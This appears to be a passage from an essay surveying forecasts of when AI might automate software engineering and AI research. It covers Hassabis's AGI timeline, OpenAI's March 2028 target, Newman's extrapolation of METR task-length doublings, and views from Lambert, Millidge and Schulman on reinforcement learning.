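The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as seeing a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, though he says it still needs several major advances, including continual learning, long-term planning and better memory. He and Karpathy agree on much of what is missing but differ on how long they expect it to take to build.

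OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Chiang notes in a summary of an interview with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may set a target it expects to miss. Newman considers the target inconsistent with the trend in METR's measurements unless there is a major breakthrough.

Newman bases his own dates on that trend rather than on a rate of one bit a month. He argues that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours. Getting there from two-hour tasks takes about 16 doublings of task length. AI would reach that point around the beginning of 2035 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the early 2030s if each takes four. He would add a few years to the slower estimate to account for reliability, and he warns that both estimates depend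 on a single graph.

METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 leaves about 14 doublings. By the same method, the doublings would be complete in 2034 at the slower rate or early 2031 at the faster one. Estimates rose from two hours to 11.3 in less than a year, which is closer to the faster rate.

A reader who researches language models replied that projects at AI companies are much smaller, usually lasting three or four months. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would handle a project that takes two or three people three to six months. That is 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, which the trend reaches between August 2028 and February 2029 at four months per doubling. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how large a project AI must manage before it can transform its own development.

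Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects them to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. But in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that easier experiments won't make the models dramatically different in nature. His forecast depends on what faster engineering can achieve rather than how much models can learn from a reward.

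Millidge says he initially agreed with arguments like Ord's about the low number of bits per episode, and was puzzled for a long time by the continued success of reinforcement learning. He now thinks a few well-aimed bits are enough for a well-prepared model. In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked him for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge answered that models might keep excelling in training environments without generalising beyond them, while continual learning remained unsolved. He thought this unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice. Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed about the risk and added that models' weaker judgement and poor checking of their own work could also continue to limit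 them. Neither mentioned the number of bits per episode in his answer.
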